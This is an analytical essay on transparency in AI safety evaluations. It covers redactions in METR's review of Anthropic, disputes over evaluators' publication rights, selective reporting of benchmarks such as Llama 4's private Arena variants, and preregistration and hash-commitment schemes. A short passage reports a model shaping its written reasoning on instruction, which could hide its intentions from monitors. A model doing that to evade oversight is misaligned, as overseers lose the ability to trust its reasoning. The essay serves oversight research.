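The public wording accurately stated Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate came to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. A drug company would do something similar if it announced that a result had missed the 5% significance test without adding that the p value was 5.1%. Brinsa's account is secondhand, but an outside reader of the full file is well placed to notice the kind of discrepancy it describes.

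In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader told only that the acceleration was "not yet" twofold would have had less reason to suspect this.

### What Anthropic cut

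Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and used it extensively. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had best informed those conclusions. Mowshowitz says the cuts included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. This is a serious loss, because that analysis is among the most useful evidence for judging whether the pace will rise.

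METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. This is much better than unannounced redaction because readers at least know where the gaps are, but they can't check the reasoning that fills them. Brinsa quotes METR as saying that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

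METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, shows that such heavy redaction is avoidable. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions. That report examined whether agents might act against their developers' wishes, a subject that probably requires fewer details of how a company trains its models.

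A company can also leave evidence out of its report before anyone redacts a review. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

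### The dispute over publication rights

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies worried that evaluators working inside one developer could carry its secrets to another. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

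*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to the two people, both companies had wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods and findings and what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes confidential details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

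The November assessment only partly fits Anthropic's description. METR had worked with the company before and reached its own conclusions, but it could not publish most of the evidence it considered most important.

On 27 November the UK House of Commons committee for business and science asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment by 4 December or, failing that, an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

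Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She gave this as a general reason for all the redactions and did not address each one. She said Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. She called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

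The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He accepted that there was a case for withholding commercially sensitive material from the public, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic's answer will show whether it objects only to publication or also to scrutiny by people other than its chosen evaluators.

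### The case for secrecy

Anthropic has two main arguments for withholding evidence. One is that some of it could help people misuse a model. For example, a full account of how testers drew out a model's knowledge of biological weapons might serve as instructions. The standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed already lets developers withhold such details if a third party has seen them.

The other argument is commercial, and it is stronger in AI than in medicine. A rival that reads an FDA review learns that a drug works, but patents usually stop it from selling a copy. AI developers depend much more on secrecy to protect their training methods, so a rival could use a disclosed method almost at once. Disclosure also raises a safety concern, because details that show how to build stronger models faster could speed up the whole industry, including developers with weaker safeguards. Sam McCandlish,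 the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made this argument when he defended the redactions, according to Brinsa. He also acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

The FDA can often separate intellectual property from evidence of risk, withholding a drug's recipe while publishing the trial results. The same division would work for many AI evaluations, since a score on a virology test reveals little about how a developer trained the model. It works badly for a study of research acceleration, where the evidence includes computing budgets, training methods and the scores of secret models. Reuters quotes a person familiar with earlier dealings as saying that the overlap between the two was a source of arguments and redactions.

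The commercial argument is therefore a good reason not to post everything METR saw online, but a weaker reason to withhold it from someone who would read it in confidence. Each extra reader does add some risk of a leak. The argument also weakens with time, because a training method that gives one company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. Anthropic could commit to releasing the redacted passages after a set delay, but White's letter gives no date.

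Secrecy causes another problem even if METR's judgment is excellent. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop proper safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgment. Other researchers need to see the evidence to learn which measurements are informative and which are misleading. Turner's findings were useful partly because anyone could check them against the FDA's reviews, as other researchers later did.

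### Who controls the file?

The practical differences between an FDA review and METR's two main assessments come down to control of the evidence.

| | FDA drug review | METR, October 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer sees | All relevant trials and their data | Anthropic's internal report | Selected internal data, the private report and about 15 interviews |
| Who holds the complete file | The company and, for the trials submitted, the FDA | Anthropic | Anthropic |
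| Power to demand more | The FDA can refuse approval | None | None; Anthropic could decline requests |
| Who decides on redactions | The FDA, under disclosure law | Anthropic, which could also veto publication | Anthropic |
| What the public loses | Trade secrets, patient data and sometimes results | Nothing from the review itself | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill and has no authority over the company that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also challenges METR's independence. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors.

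METR's ties evidently did not stop it from criticising Anthropic's wording and publishing an uncomfortable estimate in its November assessment, which came after Gyges wrote. The point about authority is harder to answer. The FDA also has ties to industry, and company fees pay for much of its drug review work. But a company that dislikes the FDA's questions can't choose another regulator or end the review and sell the drug anyway. If METR asks too much, Anthropic can refuse or decline to invite it back.

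Government evaluators do not necessarily have more power. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models with developers' cooperation. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, was reportedly ordered to pause its public reports. Such a pause would leave the public without the government's findings even when a developer had cooperated fully.

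## What has been left out of AI evaluation reports?

METR could tell that Anthropic had left examples out of its public risk report only because it had read the internal version. Readers of a model report rarely have a second document to compare it with. Evidence can go missing at several points between the plan for a test and the published result:

| Omission | Invented example | Closest documented case |
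|---|---|---|
| Planned but not run | A developer promises a virology test and releases the model without running it | Risk tiers missing from OpenAI's recent system cards |
| Run but not reported | It runs the test and leaves out the score | Examples that only Anthropic's internal risk report contained |
| Reported in a weaker form | It publishes the score on an easier version of the test | OpenAI's o3 on a virology test |
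| Run on several variants, with only the best shown | It tests ten versions of the model and publishes the best score | Meta's tests before the release of Llama 4 |
| Judged by a criterion chosen afterwards | It sees the score, then decides what score would count as dangerous | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI disputes this |
| Whole report missing or late | It releases the model with no report | Most releases by nine Chinese developers |

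Some of these cases may have innocent explanations, and outsiders can't always tell which kind of omission they are looking at.

### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence concerns developers that test several variants of a model, because some ran these tests on another organisation's website. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model uses the votes to give each model a score that accounts for the strength of its opponents. On the usual scale for such scores, voters who pick a winner choose a model with a 100-point lead over its opponent about 64% of the time. The leaderboard became one of the most influential rankings in AI.

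*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that some developers were also testing unreleased variants on the site. A developer could submit many variants at once, see their scores, release the best and withdraw the rest. The public never saw the withdrawn variants' scores.

The researchers counted these variants by sampling the site's contests between January and March 2025 and tracing the unlisted models to their developers. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had 16 more on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

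Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, along with the four private variants Cohere submitted for their experiments.

### The best of 27

Even if Meta's 27 variants were equally good, their scores would differ because a limited number of people voted on each one. The standard error measures how far chance typically moves a score. If these chance errors follow a normal curve, a single variant has a 2.28% chance of scoring more than two standard errors too high. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

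The average excess can be calculated in the same way. If Φ(x) is the chance that one variant's error is below x standard errors, the chance that the largest of 27 errors is below x is Φ(x)^27. The largest error therefore has a mean of 2.00 standard errors. A developer that tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the highest score should expect that score to be about two standard errors too high. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a developer that wanted its model to look safe could publish the lowest score instead, which would on average be about two standard errors too low.

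Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to the Arena twice without telling the site's operators that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high.

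Variants of a model usually differ in quality too. The researchers also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. They scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. Part of that 38-point gap may be chance, but a developer that could test both on the Arena would know which one voters there preferred.

The paper's estimates of the total gain are less reliable. In one simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, but a summary box in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only ten variants. If the simulated scores follow a normal curve, their standard deviation would be about 27 points for the first estimate and about 65 for the second. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how much the researchers assume variants differ. They never saw the scores of Meta's variants,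 so they could not say how much Meta had gained.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, made a broader accusation. He told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged': Departing Meta AI Chief Confirms Llama 4 Benchmark Manipulation*. If so, readers could have credited one model with a set of scores that no single model had achieved. LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start his own company and openly criticized Meta's AI work. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* reports that when outsiders had trouble reproducing the results, Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had blamed differences between cloud services.

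### The operators' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected the 100-point figure because it came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

New votes reduce the effect of luck, because votes cast after a developer has chosen its variant are not biased by that choice. If the variant's score starts 20 points too high and the variant then collects as many new votes as it already had, the excess falls to about 10 points. The standard error also shrinks as votes accumulate, so a developer gains less from luck when the private test is longer.

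New votes do not remove a variant's advantage if Arena voters really do prefer it. The operators consider that advantage legitimate and say that a good benchmark should help developers find their best models. This defence is reasonable if the developer releases the same variant that it tested. But a developer that submitted only one variant could rank below a slightly weaker rival that had chosen its entry from 27 variants, and readers of the leaderboard would not know why.

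The operators first replied on social media that they published only the score of the model a developer released. The software developer Simon Willison objected that their reply ignored the main problem, which was that developers could submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best. He added that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how well each company was doing at building useful models.

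The two sides also disagreed about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. Some developers may not have known that they could test privately, which would explain why the researchers saw no variants from universities, although academic laboratories also build fewer models.

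Each extra variant that a developer tests privately also brings it more of the users' prompts, which it can use for training. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The Arena's operators pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI model as the judge, so this result does not show that a model would gain as much with the Arena's human voters.

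The researchers' main recommendation was that the Arena permanently publish the score of every variant submitted, including private ones. The operators instead planned to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models at once, and to remove the label once the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The label would temporarily warn readers that the score might partly reflect luck, but they still could not see the other variants' scores.

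### An easier virology test

A developer can publish an accurate result from a version of a test that hides a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test that required a single correct answer to each question. The test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59%.

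SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no progress in virology from o1 to o3, but on the harder version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

This is not evidence that OpenAI concealed anything. SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, and OpenAI stated which version it had used. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final set, so the two pairs of scores are not strictly comparable. In a separate test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and clearly explained the change.

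The example does show how much a developer could hide if it ran both versions of the test and wanted its new model to look no more dangerous than the last one. It could publish only the tie and truthfully describe the test that produced it. Readers would see nothing wrong unless they knew about the other result.

Careful wording can have a similar effect. For example, Anthropic wrote publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast, while it privately estimated the speedup at just under twofold.

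### Risk tiers that did not appear

Outsiders are more likely to notice a missing assessment if the developer has promised it. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI responded in May with a document that covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For most of these, it describes three tiers of increasing risk.

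*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had not assigned these tiers in the system cards for its major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI said that it was confident it had complied, and said that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, was still the foundation of its safety work.

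OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) leaves out less than it has been accused of leaving out. It rates the models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, under the older policy, and finds that none reached "High" in AI self-improvement, which is one part of loss of control. It mainly lacks a rating for the rest of the loss-of-control category, including a model's ability to deceive people and evade monitoring.

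OpenAI did publish some evidence on that subject. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, OpenAI reported in its system card that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, shaped its written reasoning as instructed 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for its predecessor. This could help a model hide its intentions from people who monitor its reasoning. The rate is still low, but without a tier, readers can't tell whether OpenAI thought the increase mattered.

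The promise was also loosely worded. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. It sets out no tiers for harmful manipulation. It also says that details of the assessments will appear "in system cards or in other reporting", so a system card could omit them.

OpenAI may have skipped the loss-of-control assessment or completed one and kept the result private. Forlini's report does not establish which, and outsiders cannot tell an unreported test from one that was never run.

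### Rules clarified with the results

The criterion for judging a result can matter as much as the test. METR measured how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could handle and got 11.3 hours when it counted the model's shortcuts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR reported both figures, but a developer that saw both and published only one could make the same model look ordinary or far ahead of its rivals.

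In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework called for special safeguards at that level, to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

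OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cybersecurity risk and the ability to work independently for long periods. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it said it had no definitive way to measure it.

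Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rule before the release.

OpenAI may have always understood the rule this way. But it published the clarification in the same report as the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it chose this reading before or after it saw them. Readers of the trial of moderate drinking had the same problem with "glycaemic control". A clarification dated before the tests would have answered the question, whether or not people agreed with the rule.

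OpenAI's newer framework only partly solves this problem. The company says it decides in advance which scores suggest that a model has reached a new tier, but it describes the tiers in words and does not give the scores. It makes the final decision through a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. That may be sensible, since a single benchmark can mislead, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to the scores it had chosen.

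### Releases without a safety report

When a developer publishes no safety results at all, the omission is easy to see. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, looked for results from nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises its findings on 857 models released between 2021 and mid-September 2026:

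| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result that it could match to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

Of the 31 models with a result, 22 had none available at launch, when people were deciding whether to use them. A result published months later can still help researchers but can't inform those decisions.

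The count may make the companies look worse than they are. It goes back to 2021, when safety reports were less common everywhere. It also probably gives small updates the same weight as major new models, though a developer might reasonably rely on one set of tests for several closely related releases. The companies may also have run tests they did not publish, so the figures measure disclosure, not how much testing took place.

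### The tests that nobody can count

Even when developers publish a report, they disclose little about how they chose the benchmarks in it. According to Carro and colleagues, developers justify the choice in recent system cards mainly by a benchmark's popularity, and reveal very little about whether they also ran others.

A missing score is weak evidence that a model did badly on a test. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 reported no scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models already score so highly on these tests that the results hardly distinguish them. A developer may also leave out a test because it costs too much to run, or because the result would not help sell the model.

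Outsiders can run a public benchmark themselves, which sometimes exposes a problem. *GardenBench* (2026) mentions cases in which independent researchers obtained lower scores than a model's developer had reported. Weaker prompts or fewer attempts by the outsiders can also cause such a gap. Outsiders can't repeat a private test or test a variant that the developer never released.

The known cases are also a poor guide to how common omissions are. Meta's private variants left traces on a public website, and the Midas Project could look for OpenAI's risk tiers because OpenAI had described them in advance. Outsiders have neither kind of evidence when a developer runs a test on its own computers and never announces it.

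The FDA's files listed 74 antidepressant trials, so Turner's team could calculate that 23 of them were unpublished. No comparable list exists of the tests that AI developers have run, so nobody outside the companies can estimate how often they leave unfavourable ones out of their reports.

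## How would an AI evaluation be registered in advance, and what would that expose?

A registry would give outsiders the list of tests they now lack, provided developers entered each test before running it. Few people have tried this in AI. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) noted in *Reproducibility* that AI research venues did not require preregistration, and that efforts such as the 2020 and 2021 NeurIPS workshops on the subject drew few papers. PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, gives the fullest instructions so far.

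### PREP-Eval step by step

The protocol has six phases, shown here with an invented virology test:

| Phase | What the evaluators do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State why they are testing, what they will measure and what a successful evaluation would look like | Decide whether a new model needs extra safeguards for biology |
| 2. Evaluation design | Compare the available methods, justify a choice and specify the analysis | Choose 100 open-ended questions over a multiple-choice quiz, and plan to report the average score |
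| 3. Project plan | Write the plan, circulate it for comment and register it (step 3.2) | File the plan on 1 September |
| 4. Data collection | Try out the set-up, then run the full test | Pilot ten spare questions, then run all 100 |
| 5. Data analysis | Explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check that it is robust | Calculate the average and its margin of error |
| 6. Conclusions and review | Draw conclusions and file a final report that explains any deviations (step 6.4) | Report the score and explain why two questions were dropped |

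In phase 2, the evaluators have to give a better reason for choosing a benchmark than its popularity.

At step 3.2, the evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository. They can make it public or share it only with a trusted third party, and they can remove sensitive details. They may change the plan later, even after a first look at the data, but the original stays on file for comparison.

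The PREP-Eval protocol has two gaps that make missing tests hard to find. The public learns nothing from a private plan, and each plan covers only one evaluation project, so a developer could follow the protocol faithfully for nine tests and run three others without registering them.

Carro and colleagues answer the common objection that preregistration requires too much work at the start. They reply that evaluators would have to do much of this work later anyway, and that doing it before an expensive test prevents unpleasant surprises. They admit that documenting every phase takes more effort than writing a report at the end.

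The other objection is that a fixed plan prevents exploration. Advocates of preregistration reply that evaluators can still investigate anything unexpected, as long as they make clear which analyses they planned and which they added. A plan can also include rules for changing course. In an example from Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), researchers give the model more context if it gets fewer than 20% of the pilot questions right, and switch to harder questions if it gets more than 90% right.

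According to Carro and colleagues, PREP-Eval does not suit evaluations with very short deadlines, purely exploratory work, or routine tests with well-understood methods. It also fits uplift studies less well, because those measure people as much as the model. They doubt it can cover everything a large laboratory does to test a frontier model.

These exceptions could exempt much of the testing that developers do just before a release, when they have little time and run many familiar benchmarks. But routine tests are the easiest to register, because a developer can write one plan and reuse it for each new model.

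Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples. Five apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so none shows how well advance registration would work in practice.

### Plans that evaluators have registered

Britain's AI Security Institute plans its evaluations early because it often has to test a model shortly before release. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written when it was called the AI Safety Institute, staff design, review and approve their experiments before they start setting up the model. They also draft the report beforehand, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make.

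The institute calls this preregistration, but the purposes it lists are to set clear expectations, reduce work during testing and leave enough time for quality checks. Unless it publishes the plans, outsiders can't compare them with its reports.

The plans describe how staff will tune the prompts and settings but leave out the final versions, because staff can't tune them until they have the model. Staff tune on different tasks from the ones they use for the test. This is a sensible way to register elicitation, although a reader would also want to know how much effort staff planned to spend on it.

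The largest public example is a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to produce a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet.

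The researchers registered the trial before the participants started. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, so the researchers found no significant benefit from AI.

The result for growing cells was more striking, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). Without a registered primary outcome, the researchers could have presented this subgroup result as their main finding, and readers would have had no reason to object. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which this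 result does not meet.

One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and the main result was favorable to the industry. The researchers had named the outcome measure in advance, so readers can rule out that they chose it afterwards to please a funder.

The trial also shows how to disclose a late change. The researchers registered their detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun. After it ended, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level, citing experimental constraints. They did both before learning which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a pass mark that favoured one group. An AI developer running a benchmark usually sees the scores as they come in, so a plan registered halfway through would be worth much less.

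The trial was registered but still inconclusive. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they labelled post hoc. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

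Such trials are too slow to run for every release. A researcher who worked on the trial, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes running trials perhaps twice a year to check the quicker benchmarks. The researcher also found it useful to have recorded predictions beforehand. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, so the result gave them a clear reason to revise their views.

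To judge the date of a plan, readers also need to know when the researchers first saw their data. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, lists its deviations from a registered plan, which it dates to before the preprint's release. Researchers usually have their results well before a preprint is released, so the start of data collection is a more useful date for comparison.

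### When another run costs a dollar

Recruiting 153 people is slow and expensive, which limits how often researchers can repeat a trial to get a better result. Vaccaro argues that experiments on AI agents don't have this limit. Changing a prompt and rerunning the test may take seconds and cost pennies, and researchers can leave the earlier attempts out of the finished paper.

Vaccaro demonstrated the problem by simulating anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The simulation covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none or the reverse. A researcher could report agreement among three models and omit the rest.

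Vaccaro quotes a group of economists, Horton and colleagues, who found it hard to see the benefit of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Readers can check such an experiment by rerunning it. Vaccaro replies that a rerun can confirm the published version but doesn't show how many others the researcher tried, and few reviewers have the time or money to search for them. This reply is even stronger for AI developers, because outsiders can't rerun a private test on an unreleased model.

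*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to stop researchers from trying different set-ups until one gives a favourable result. Researchers settle their method on current models, register it with a list of eligible model families, and then run it on the first eligible model released after registration, so they can't have tuned the method to that model.

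Thomas and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and Carnegie Mellon tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020. AI writing tools were not yet widely available, so the true share of AI-written reviews was presumably zero. In the other, models judged from 100 pairs of food diaries on which of two days a person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was lower in about half the pairs.

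They ran 11 set-ups on 20 models and counted a set-up as "hacked" if it produced a false effect of at least three percentage points. They then checked whether the same set-up also produced a false effect on the next model:

| Task | False effects found | Absent on the next model | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false effect on the previous model, only one did so on Grok 4.20.

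These figures may overstate how well the protocol stops manipulation, because the three-point threshold is low. A fair coin tossed 100 times will land heads at least 53 times about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 false effects in the food task were probably luck. Only two reached 59%, the level Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance, and neither reached it on the next model.

The paper's full results allow a fairer test. In the food task, 24% of all usable results crossed the threshold, and set-ups that had crossed it on one model crossed it on the next 27% of the time. Searching the old model for a helpful set-up therefore gave a researcher little advantage on the new one over picking at random. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over. The protocol seems to remove much of the benefit of searching, but it doesn't prevent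 false results.

Using a newer model without registering would not have been enough to prevent false findings. Four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false effect with at least one set-up, and a researcher free to try different set-ups could have found it. The median wait for the next eligible model was only about ten days.

A developer could register an evaluation's questions, prompts and scoring before it finishes training a new model. However, prompts tuned on an older model may draw out less of the new model's ability, which would make a dangerous model look safer. The developer could avoid this by registering a procedure for tuning the prompts, as the AI Security Institute does, along with a minimum tuning effort.

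### Twelve tests registered, nine reported

Suppose a developer is about to test a new model for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September it registers twelve tests, each with an alarm level, and one rule for the whole set. The entry for the virology test might read:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The final version, plus any other version considered for release |
| Test | All 100 questions in version 2 of the test |
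| Elicitation | Web search, ten attempts per question, and at least 40 hours of prompt tuning on separate questions |
| Scoring | Share of questions answered correctly at least once, as graded by two virologists |
| Alarm level | 60% |
| Decision rule for all twelve tests | Add safeguards before release if three or more tests reach their alarm levels |

In November the developer releases the model with a report on nine tests. The model reached the alarm level on two of them. The developer concludes that the model does not need extra safeguards.

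| Question | With the report alone | With the report and the registry |
|---|---|---|
| How many tests did the developer plan? | Unknown | Twelve |
| Which results are missing? | Unknown | Virology, sabotage and persuasion |
| When did the developer set its rule? | Unknown | By 1 September |
| Did the results call for safeguards? | Apparently not | Unknown, because one more alarm would be enough |
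| Did the developer run a thirteenth test? | Unknown | Unknown |

The registry changes how a reader should interpret the nine published results. If each of the three missing tests were as likely to reach its alarm level as the published ones (two in nine), and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one reached it would be 1 − (7/9)^3, or about 53%. The chance would be higher if the developer left them out because of their results.

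The gaps may have innocent explanations. Perhaps the virology questions leaked onto the internet, or the graders of the persuasion test fell behind. Under PREP-Eval, the developer would explain the gaps in its final report, and readers could judge whether the reasons were convincing. If the developer gave reasons for virology and persuasion but none for sabotage, readers would naturally ask why.

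The entry also lets readers check the tests that the developer did report. If the developer had published a virology score of 48% from one attempt per question, readers could see that the registered method allowed ten.

### Proving that a secret plan existed

A developer may have good reasons to keep its plan secret for a while, because the plan might reveal an unannounced model or describe questions about biological weapons. It can still publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and later use it to prove that the plan existed by the date the hash was published.

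A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to create two files with the same string.

The developer in the example would add a long random number to its plan, calculate the hash of the two together and post the hash on a public registry on 1 September. In November it would publish the plan and the random number, and anyone could recalculate the hash. If the two hashes matched, the developer must have had exactly that plan by 1 September. The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the plan by hashing likely versions of it. The date comes from the registry, so the developer must not be able to alter the registry's records.

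However, a matching hash does not prove that the developer registered no other plans. Suppose the developer wants to appear to have predicted which of three tests its model would pass. Each test has two possible results, so eight plans cover every combination. The developer could post eight hashes under different names, run the tests and reveal only the plan that matched the results.

Thomas and colleagues discuss the same problem with ordinary private registrations and point to two existing safeguards. The registry AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans, and the Open Science Framework makes private plans public after a set period. Hashes would defeat the first safeguard, because two nearly identical plans have completely different hashes. A registry that accepted hashes would therefore need the second, a date by which developers had to reveal every plan.

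A named outside body, such as a government institute, could provide another check. It would hold the full plans in confidence and publish how many the developer had filed for each model. The standard by McCaslin and colleagues already gives third parties a similar role.

### Which omissions would a registry expose?

A registry would work well against some of the six kinds of omission and poorly against others:

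| Omission | Would a registry expose it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned but not run | Yes, as a missing result | Run logs, to show that the test never took place |
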